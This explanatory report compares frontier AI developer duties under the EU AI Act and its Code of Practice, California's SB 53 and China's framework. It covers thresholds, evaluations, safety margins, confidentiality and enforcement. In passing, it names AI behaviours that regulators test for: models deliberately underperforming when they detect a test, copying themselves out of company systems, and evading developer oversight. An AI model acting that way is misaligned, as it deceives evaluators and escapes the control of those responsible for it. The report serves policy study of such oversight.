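# Disclosure duties and risk-mitigation duties for frontier AI developers

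## What the law can ask of a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. These models can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and other firms build products on them. This breadth worries governments because a model that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone make a weapon. Since 2024, the European Union, California and China have each set out what they expect developers to do about the most serious of these risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risk. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires them to publish how they manage risk and to follow what they publish. China's AI Safety Governance Framework makes recommendations.

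Lawmakers who want safer models have to judge which kind of duty, disclosure or risk mitigation, changes what developers do. The answer depends on what each duty requires in practice and which models and harms it covers.

### Which models and which catastrophes

Both binding laws identify the most capable models by the number of operations used to train them, because "the most capable models" is too vague a phrase for a statute. SB 53, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

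Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category the Act uses instead of "frontier". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It is uncertain how many models these rules cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, that in May 2026 three models were above California's threshold and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. These figures are best read as minimums because they include only models whose training Epoch AI could estimate.

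Three dangers appear in both the EU AI Act and SB 53. A model might help someone without expertise build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might find and exploit flaws in computer systems. Or its developer might lose control of it, for instance because it copies itself or trains other models. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage accompanying the AI Act and available on the European Commission's site, lists all three, along with disinformation, harmful bias and damage to democratic processes. The legal definitions differ accordingly, with *Article 3* of the AI Act defining systemic risk and SB 53 defining catastrophic risk.

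| | Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and able to spread at scale across the value chain | Foreseeable and material; the developer's work on the model, or its use, must materially contribute to the harm |
| Size of the harm | A significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
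| Kind of harm | Effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; a model's sheer reach can also be enough | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | Information available in similar form elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

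A model that fills an election campaign with forged news could pose a "systemic risk" under EU law but not a "catastrophic risk" under California's SB 53. The definitions differ even for weapons. SB 53 excludes a model that only repeats what a textbook already contains, and a foreseeable attack that would injure thirty people. A mid-2026 CSIS comparison found that no US state law covered as broad a range of models, dangers or types of harm as EU law. A biological weapon capable of mass casualties clearly meets both definitions, so it is a good case for comparing the duties themselves.

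### From advice to permission

Governments have roughly six options, listed here from weakest to strongest. They can advise developers. They can require developers to publish what they do about risk. They can require developers to follow what they published. They can require a process for finding and reducing risk, but let each developer design it. They can impose a standard written by someone other than the developer. Finally, they can forbid a developer to release a model, or even to train it, until an official approves.

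Scholars of regulation call the middle of this range management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as a ceiling on emissions, and leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, monitor the controls and correct them when they fail. American meat processors work under a rule of this type. Each plant finds the points on its own production line where it can remove or limit contamination, sets limits there and keeps records that inspectors may read.

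Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach makes most sense where the government cannot easily measure the harm and where firms differ from each other or change their technology quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions. No instrument can measure how much a model adds to the chance of an engineered epidemic, and a safeguard that suits this year's model may not suit the next. The developer also knows far more about its model than any official does, which is a reason to have the developer write the plan but also makes the plan harder for the official to judge. The criteria for a good plan need to be precise enough to enforce, but very precise criteria would take away the flexibility that justified the approach.

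Their paper also explains why a law may have to require firms both to plan and to carry out their plans. Suppose planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan is worth M to it, which it learns only by planning. Without a legal requirement, the firm plans if it expects M to exceed C, and it carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. If planning looks too expensive to the firm but M would be positive, requiring it to plan is enough. If M is negative, the firm will not carry out the plan unless the expected penalty for failing to do so is larger than the loss.

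A law that requires firms to carry out their plans but doesn't require them to plan can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a gain of $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm doesn't plan. An AI developer that had to fix every danger it found, but had no duty to test, would have the same reason not to test its model.

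Rules of this kind are also common outside food regulation. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined British content platform rules, British financial services rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act. They found that all four rely mainly on firms to govern themselves by identifying risks, installing safeguards, watching for failures and making improvements. They doubted that this approach carries over easily to AI systems that choose their own means to a goal. A firm can plan only for behaviour it can foresee, and such systems often act in ways their users cannot foresee.

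### One test result under each duty

A developer might be a month from releasing a new model when its testers find that people with no laboratory training who use the model get noticeably further through the steps of making a dangerous virus than people who have only a search engine. The result is suggestive but not proof, and delaying the release would be expensive.

If the government only gives advice, it may recommend that the developer filter out such knowledge or restrict access. The developer can follow or ignore the recommendation, and it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the test.

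Under a duty to publish, the developer has to describe its assessment and the result, at least in summary, so researchers, journalists and customers can read it and object. Yet a developer that reported the finding and released the model with no safeguards would have fully met a pure disclosure duty. SB 53 requires a report on a model when the developer makes it available to others. If the developer kept this model for its own staff, the public would get no such report, and the developer would send a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

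Suppose next that the developer has published a safety framework, which describes its risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. In it, the developer promises to release a model with this capability only behind filters that block dangerous biology questions. Where the law makes that promise binding, the filters must work before release. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The Attorney General might notice that the published report does not match the framework, or might hear from an employee, whom the act protects against retaliation. How well the public is protected depends on the wording of the promise, because a framework that commits the developer only to consider suitable safeguards gives the Attorney General little to enforce.

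Where the law requires a risk process, a developer must act on a test result that shows danger, even if it promised little. It must investigate the source of the danger, choose and test safeguards, and continue this work after release. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition of the act, describes this as continuous assessment and mitigation, with evaluation in particular before a model first reaches the market. The developer still chooses the filters and proposes how much remaining risk is acceptable. In Europe, it reports mainly to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Confidentiality rules cover what the office receives, so the public may learn nothing about the test.

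An external standard binds the developer even if its own analysis finds the risk tolerable, and an inspector or auditor checks whether it has complied. The standard could bar release if untrained people using the model complete more than a given share of the steps. It could also require a specific safeguard, such as the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, included a shutdown requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The hard part is agreeing on a numerical threshold, and neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains one for this danger.

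The strictest arrangement requires a developer to get permission. The developer submits its test results and waits for a decision, so officials learn of the danger before the public does and can refuse. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but American policy has since moved away from it. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software flaws, the White House studied an order that would have put such models through a government process before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. A developer that joined might show officials the virus result early, but it would not need their consent to release the model.

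### Where the three regimes stand

China's framework is at the advisory end. A national standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* dates the first version to 9 September 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* dates version 2.0 to 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 already covered the danger in the example, with a warning about the spread of knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). TC260 released the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Its preface also urges vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people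 can predict or control.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) set out. The duty to comply makes the law more demanding than a California Assembly committee analysis suggested when it called the bill "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety. The legislature did not expect publication alone to be enough, and the act states that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

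EU law goes further. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires a developer to evaluate its model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or tampering. The European Commission could not punish a breach until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first tool, and these powers as a fallback when talks are not enough. Article 55 also leaves room for a stronger kind of duty, because a developer that meets a European harmonised standard, once one exists, will be legally presumed to comply.

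Disclosure duties and risk-mitigation duties therefore differ only in degree. A company that must publish a risk assessment has to carry one out in practice, so Coglianese and Lazer classed disclosure rules as "elementary" management-based rules when they aim to make managers pay attention to the harm their firm may do. SB 53 goes further by requiring the developer's framework to explain how it sets danger thresholds and how it reviews safeguards before release. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risk but relies on them to work out what the reductions should be.

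Disclosure duties are also not always weaker than risk-mitigation duties. A Massachusetts law requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but it keeps the plans from the public and doesn't require factories to carry them out. A developer with a demanding framework under SB 53 is more tightly constrained, even though its duty began as a duty to disclose.

The two AI laws differ most for a developer that commits to little in its framework. SB 53 requires the framework to address every topic on the act's list but sets no minimum standard for what the developer commits to, so a weak framework is hard to violate. In Europe, the same developer would still have to mitigate risks, and the Commission could require a particular safeguard or ask it to withdraw the model.

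## The EU duty to evaluate, mitigate and secure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act creates the duty to reduce risk in four short clauses, none of which specifies how much risk is too much. The detail is in the forty-page Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can comply with the law without following the Code, but most large developers have signed it, so it is the best guide to what the duty means in practice.

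### Which developers the duty covers

The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The number of operations used in training is a proxy for this, so passing 10²⁵ creates only a presumption that a model meets the test. Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a developer to notify the Commission when its model meets the test. Developers must give this notice when they expect a model to cross the threshold, even if it is still in training, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the Act copes with AI systems that pursue goals with little human oversight.

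When notifying the Commission, a developer may argue that a specific characteristic of its model prevents it from posing systemic risk despite its capabilities. The Commission then decides whether to accept the argument, as the accounting firm EY (2025) explained. A developer gains little by not notifying the Commission, since the Commission can still designate a model that it learns about in other ways.

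For a model below the threshold, the Commission can start the designation itself or act on an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, among other things. The developer can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

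Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from the duties to evaluate, mitigate and secure. Article 53 spares open-source developers some of the paperwork required for general-purpose models, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

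### What the four clauses demand

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55 as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. Clause (a) requires the developer to evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do what it should refuse to do. Routine benchmark scores would be weak evidence here. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

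Clause (b) contains the central duty, which is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", along with their sources, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The word "possible" means that the developer cannot wait for proof or an accident before acting. However, "mitigate" means only to lessen. A filter that stopped one in ten dangerous biology questions would mitigate the risk in the dictionary sense, and the clause does not rule out that reading by adding a threshold such as "to an acceptable level".

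Under clause (c), the developer must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. Developers have to start keeping logs before an incident occurs, because they will need them to explain what happened. The Code adds reporting deadlines, which are shorter for more serious harms.

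Clause (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model is a file of numerical parameters, often called its weights. Anyone who steals the file can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so poor security can undo the developer's work under clause (b).

None of the four clauses requires the developer to publish anything.

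### The Code and its alternatives

Article 55(2) lets a developer rely on the Code until a European harmonised standard exists. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and write that following the Code brings a legal presumption of compliance, but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and the Code's statement of objectives warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory knows what the AI Office will look for, but the office may still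 find that it has not complied.

The Code exists because lawmakers added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, in provisions with little detail, and formal standard-setting was too slow to fill the gap. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting over nine months, with more than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. Gardhouse and colleagues report complaints near the end that several American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the text. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, still judged the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

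### From a list of risks to a release decision

A signatory must first approve its safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework must include risk thresholds, safeguards, and an estimate of when the signatory will build a model that crosses a threshold none of its models has yet reached. The signatory must review the framework at least once a year and record how and why it made any changes.

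The developer then looks for risks in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever it finds, every signatory must assess four risks. Three are dangers that the AI Act shares with SB 53: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

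The analysis that follows combines outside information, tests of the model, an account of how its capabilities could lead to harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate may be a probability, a grid, or a word such as "moderate". The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

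For the developer whose testers found that its model helps untrained people towards making a dangerous virus, this means testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests, with any tools a determined amateur could obtain. If release is a month away, the developer barely has time to run the test properly once more.

The developer next compares the result with its acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have set "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of risk defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case, it must explain why applying the criteria ensures that the risk is acceptable.

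The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities, better tools improve the model after release, or users find a way around the safeguards. Suppose a framework sets the limit at untrained users completing 50 percent of the steps towards making a virus, and the test group completed 42 percent. The developer would have to treat the limit as crossed with a margin of ten percentage points, but not with a margin of five. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

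A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding. The commitment covers development and use as well as release, but how far the Act itself applies to unreleased models is a harder legal question.

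The developer chooses which safeguards to use. The European Commission's Code suggests options such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering questions and answers, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages, but it requires none of them. The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, and the developer must also test whether they do. In the virus example, a biology filter that users could get past by rephrasing a question would not justify crossing the line.

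The Code comes closer to prescribing the means for security. The developer sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups without state backing, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no prior access to the company. They must also include insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. The goal must cover hackers working for a government only if the developer expects, or should expect, to be attacked by them.

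An appendix lists security measures, including a register of every copy of the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks on staff and a review at least every six months of who has access. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

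### Outside testers and the model report

As a rule, a signatory must supplement its own evaluations by bringing in qualified outside evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code came out. To qualify, the new model must pose no materially different danger, score no higher on relevant benchmarks except by a negligible or harmless margin, and have no known feature that would materially add to the risk.

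The other exception applies if the developer searches early for outside evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none who are qualified. It may then release the model without outside testing, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This should widen its safety margin, though the developer again chooses by how much.

After release, the signatory must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it cannot normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

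The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a model report. The report mainly consists of a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the reasoning would fail. It also includes the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer updates the report if something undermines the justification, and generally every six months for its most capable models on the market.

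The AI Office gets the report by the day of release and does not have to approve it. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends the justification without delay. The regulator could therefore receive the full evidence on the virus test three weeks after the public starts using the model.

### Who decides how much risk is too much

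One could object that this is not a substantive duty because the developer assesses its own compliance. It sets the risk tiers, the safety margin and the safeguards, then decides whether the outcome is acceptable, and no official numerical limit constrains that decision.

Levy and Perl found no such number in any of the major AI frameworks they compared. They contrasted this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate for AI systems, and that statistical tests then establish an upper bound on a system's true rate. But their tests measure how often a system errs under random disturbances and don't cover deliberate attacks. Coaxing a model into helping with a virus is a deliberate attack, so even if an authority set an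 acceptable rate for this danger, there would still be no test for it.

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute much of the developer's discretion to two terms used throughout the Code, "appropriate" and "state of the art". A signatory chooses the measures it thinks fit those terms and justifies its choice. They accept that this may help the rules keep pace with technology, but they expect developers to interpret the terms differently and enforcement to be weaker as a result.

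The Code's wording sets some limits. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which excludes a measure chosen only because it is cheap. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the practices that developers accept among themselves, so they cannot lower the standard by agreeing on weaker practices. The framework as a whole must be state of the art. A developer would therefore break its commitment under the Code by writing an undemanding framework, whereas under SB 53 the same framework would just be easy to comply with.

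These limits constrain a developer's methods more than its risk tolerance. Experts can say which of two tests draws more capability out of a model, but it is much less clear what it would mean for one company's risk tolerance to be "state of the art" and another's to fall behind. The Code also does not outright forbid a developer from loosening a tier that its new model has just crossed, though the developer would have to explain the change in writing and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days.

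The best reply to the objection is that the AI Office can contest the criteria. It receives every signatory's unredacted framework, so it can see when one company sets its threshold for unacceptable risk well above its rivals'. Following the Code does not settle whether a developer has met its legal duty, so the office can still argue that a developer followed its own process but failed to mitigate the risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can require mitigation once its own evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, or can accept a developer's offer to do more and make that offer binding.

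The strength of the reply depends partly on the law. If a developer resisted, the Commission would have to defend the view that "mitigate" implies reducing risk to some level, and that this developer chose the wrong level. A company with good lawyers has room to argue, because the law is open to interpretation. Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge Commentary, remarked in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable reading.

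It depends even more on expertise, because the AI Office needs staff who can judge the tests behind a safety margin in order to dispute it. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's staff at 125 in late 2025, spread over six units, several of which are not involved in supervising frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The office's senior technical staff earn a base salary of about $52,000 to $109,000, against $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and far more at the companies the office oversees. The office also has no settled source of computing power for running its own tests, and if it cannot test a model independently, it has to argue from the developer's evidence. These figures are a year old, and the situation may have improved.

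A more assertive AI Office would not satisfy everyone. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that vague definitions let companies and the Commission make political choices that the EU treaties reserve for the legislature. On that view, moving a decision from a developer to Commission officials would still leave it with an unelected body. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, similarly argues that the Act should have resolved uncertainty about systemic risk but instead builds it into the law.

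Palumbo's argument is strongest for interests such as "society as a whole", where people disagree about what counts as harm. Everyone agrees that a man-made epidemic would be harmful, but it is still a political question how improbable one must be before a company may sell a useful product, and the legislature did not answer it.

The EU duty is therefore substantive in one important respect, because a signatory that judges its own model too dangerous must not release it. But the developer decides what counts as too dangerous until the AI Office has the evidence, staff and will to challenge that decision.

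### What stays confidential

Article 55(3) puts most of the documents that would let an outsider judge a safety margin under the Act's confidentiality rules.

| Document | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety framework | AI Office, without redactions | Within five business days of the developer's approval |
| Model report | AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
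| Detailed records of architecture, tests and safeguards | AI Office, on request | The developer keeps them for at least ten years after release |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | By deadlines that depend on the harm |
| Summaries of the framework and model report | The public, with sensitive parts removed | Only where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |

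A signatory has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it makes the initial judgement about what is necessary. It does not have to publish a summary of the report on a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. Developers may publish more than is required, and outside evaluators can publish what they find.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a useful report on the virus test would include sample answers from a model with its safeguards off, and those should not be published. Confidentiality may also make developers more open about weaknesses in their safeguards. But it prevents researchers and journalists from checking whether the AI Office asked the right questions, so public scrutiny cannot make up for a weak regulator.

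### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories in 2026. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so it has no practical effect yet on small signatories with modest models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to the full process: the acceptance criteria, the rule against proceeding, the outside evaluators and the model reports. The AI Office can compare their conduct with a detailed text they accepted.

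xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. This puts it in the same position as OpenAI on catastrophic risk, but it has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta has publicly opposed the Code and refused to sign it. It is still bound by all four clauses of Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, and it must persuade the Commission that its own means of compliance are adequate. In principle, this gives Meta more freedom, because it has not promised to hire outside evaluators or file a model report every six months, and it could propose a quite different way of deciding what risk is acceptable. But it has no agreed text to cite if the Commission disagrees, and officials will probably compare its approach with what its competitors do under the Code. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed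 either, and they would face the same task with any model that the Act classes as a systemic risk.

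## California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers cannot opt out of SB 53, whereas Meta could decline to sign the EU's Code of Practice and look for its own way to comply with the law behind it. SB 53's terms fill only a few pages and are codified in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

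### Which developers owe which duties

SB 53 also applies to a company that has started training a model and intends to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the company's duties can begin before the model is finished. The $500 million test for "large" developers uses the combined gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A big technology company therefore cannot avoid the "large" category by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue.

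Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, though. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the most capable models in the world, but stay in the lower tier because it has nothing to sell yet. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, which would have included more such companies. Lawmakers raised it to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last month in the legislature.

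| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
| Publish and justify a material change to the framework | Large developers | Within 30 days | Anyone |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
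| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large developers | By the same release | Anyone |
| Send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Always | Does not apply |
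| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | Always | Does not apply |

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that published no transparency report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

### What goes into the documents

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics. Four concern whether a model is safe enough: how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, how it finds and responds to safety incidents, and how it makes sure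 its staff carry out the framework. The remaining three topics are its use of national, international and industry standards, its rules for updating the framework, and its management of risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

The framework's rules for updating are important because in them the developer decides how much it can modify a model before it must publish a new transparency report. A developer that makes many small improvements to a released model could set a high threshold and publish fewer reports.

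The developer must review its framework every year but need only change it "as appropriate". When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The developer could loosen a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons weeks later. It is unclear from the text whether the old version would still bind the developer in the meantime.

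The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They may put all this in a system card, the document on tests and safeguards that the leading companies already publish with a new model.

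A large developer's reporting therefore depends on what it promised in its framework. It has to summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework, so if the framework doesn't include a test of whether untrained people can use the model to make a virus, the developer may have no result to summarise.

Citizens cannot use California's public records law to obtain the summaries of internal risk assessments that Cal OES receives. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that lawmakers had earlier planned to make such assessments public. The change keeps sensitive details from people who might misuse them, but prevents outside scrutiny at the stage when a model may have the fewest safeguards.

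The ban on false statements covers more than these documents and would apply to a misleading interview or blog post about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere but careless assurance could still break the law.

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send the full text to the state, so an official who suspected that a redaction hid a weak safeguard would have to demand it.

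### Ten topics and no minimum standard

SB 53 doesn't require any particular test or safeguard, or set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could address outside evaluators by writing that it doesn't use any.

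In the virus example, one developer might promise not to release its model until an outside laboratory confirms that its filters stop 99 percent of dangerous biology questions. Another might promise only "suitable" safeguards and still meet the act's requirement to describe its approach.

The act probably requires a framework to have at least a little substance. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. The Attorney General could argue that a page of good intentions contains no protocols and so is not a framework. The act also requires courts to read it liberally in light of its purposes. This argument might work against an empty document, but it would be weak against a detailed one with lenient thresholds.

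No state agency has clear authority to raise the minimum requirements for frameworks. From 2027 the Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on which models and companies the law should cover, and Cal OES can make rules that accept certain federal incident-reporting standards in place of California's. Neither power covers what frameworks must contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Without new legislation, officials would have to make that choice through lawsuits or through guidance that developers may ignore.

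Opinions differ on how much the act achieves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the yearly updates and quarterly summaries as continuing oversight and reads the act as containing a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate. This is too generous, because the act's sentence about due care is among the legislature's findings, which state the reasons for the act and impose no obligation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the act provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This describes the documents well but omits the consequences a developer can face if it discloses an intention and then acts differently.

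### Making a developer keep its word

Section 22757.15 of the code lists failing "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" among the breaches for which a large developer may have to pay a civil penalty. This makes SB 53 more than a disclosure law. Before 2026, a company that departed from a safety policy it had voluntarily published could face criticism and perhaps a complaint that it had misled customers. Now a large developer that departs from its framework violates the law, and the Attorney General does not have to show that the departure misled anyone or that harm followed.

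The clause is also stricter in one respect than the ban on false statements, because the good-faith defence covers only statements. The act contains no such defence for a developer that honestly misunderstood its own framework and released a model too early, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

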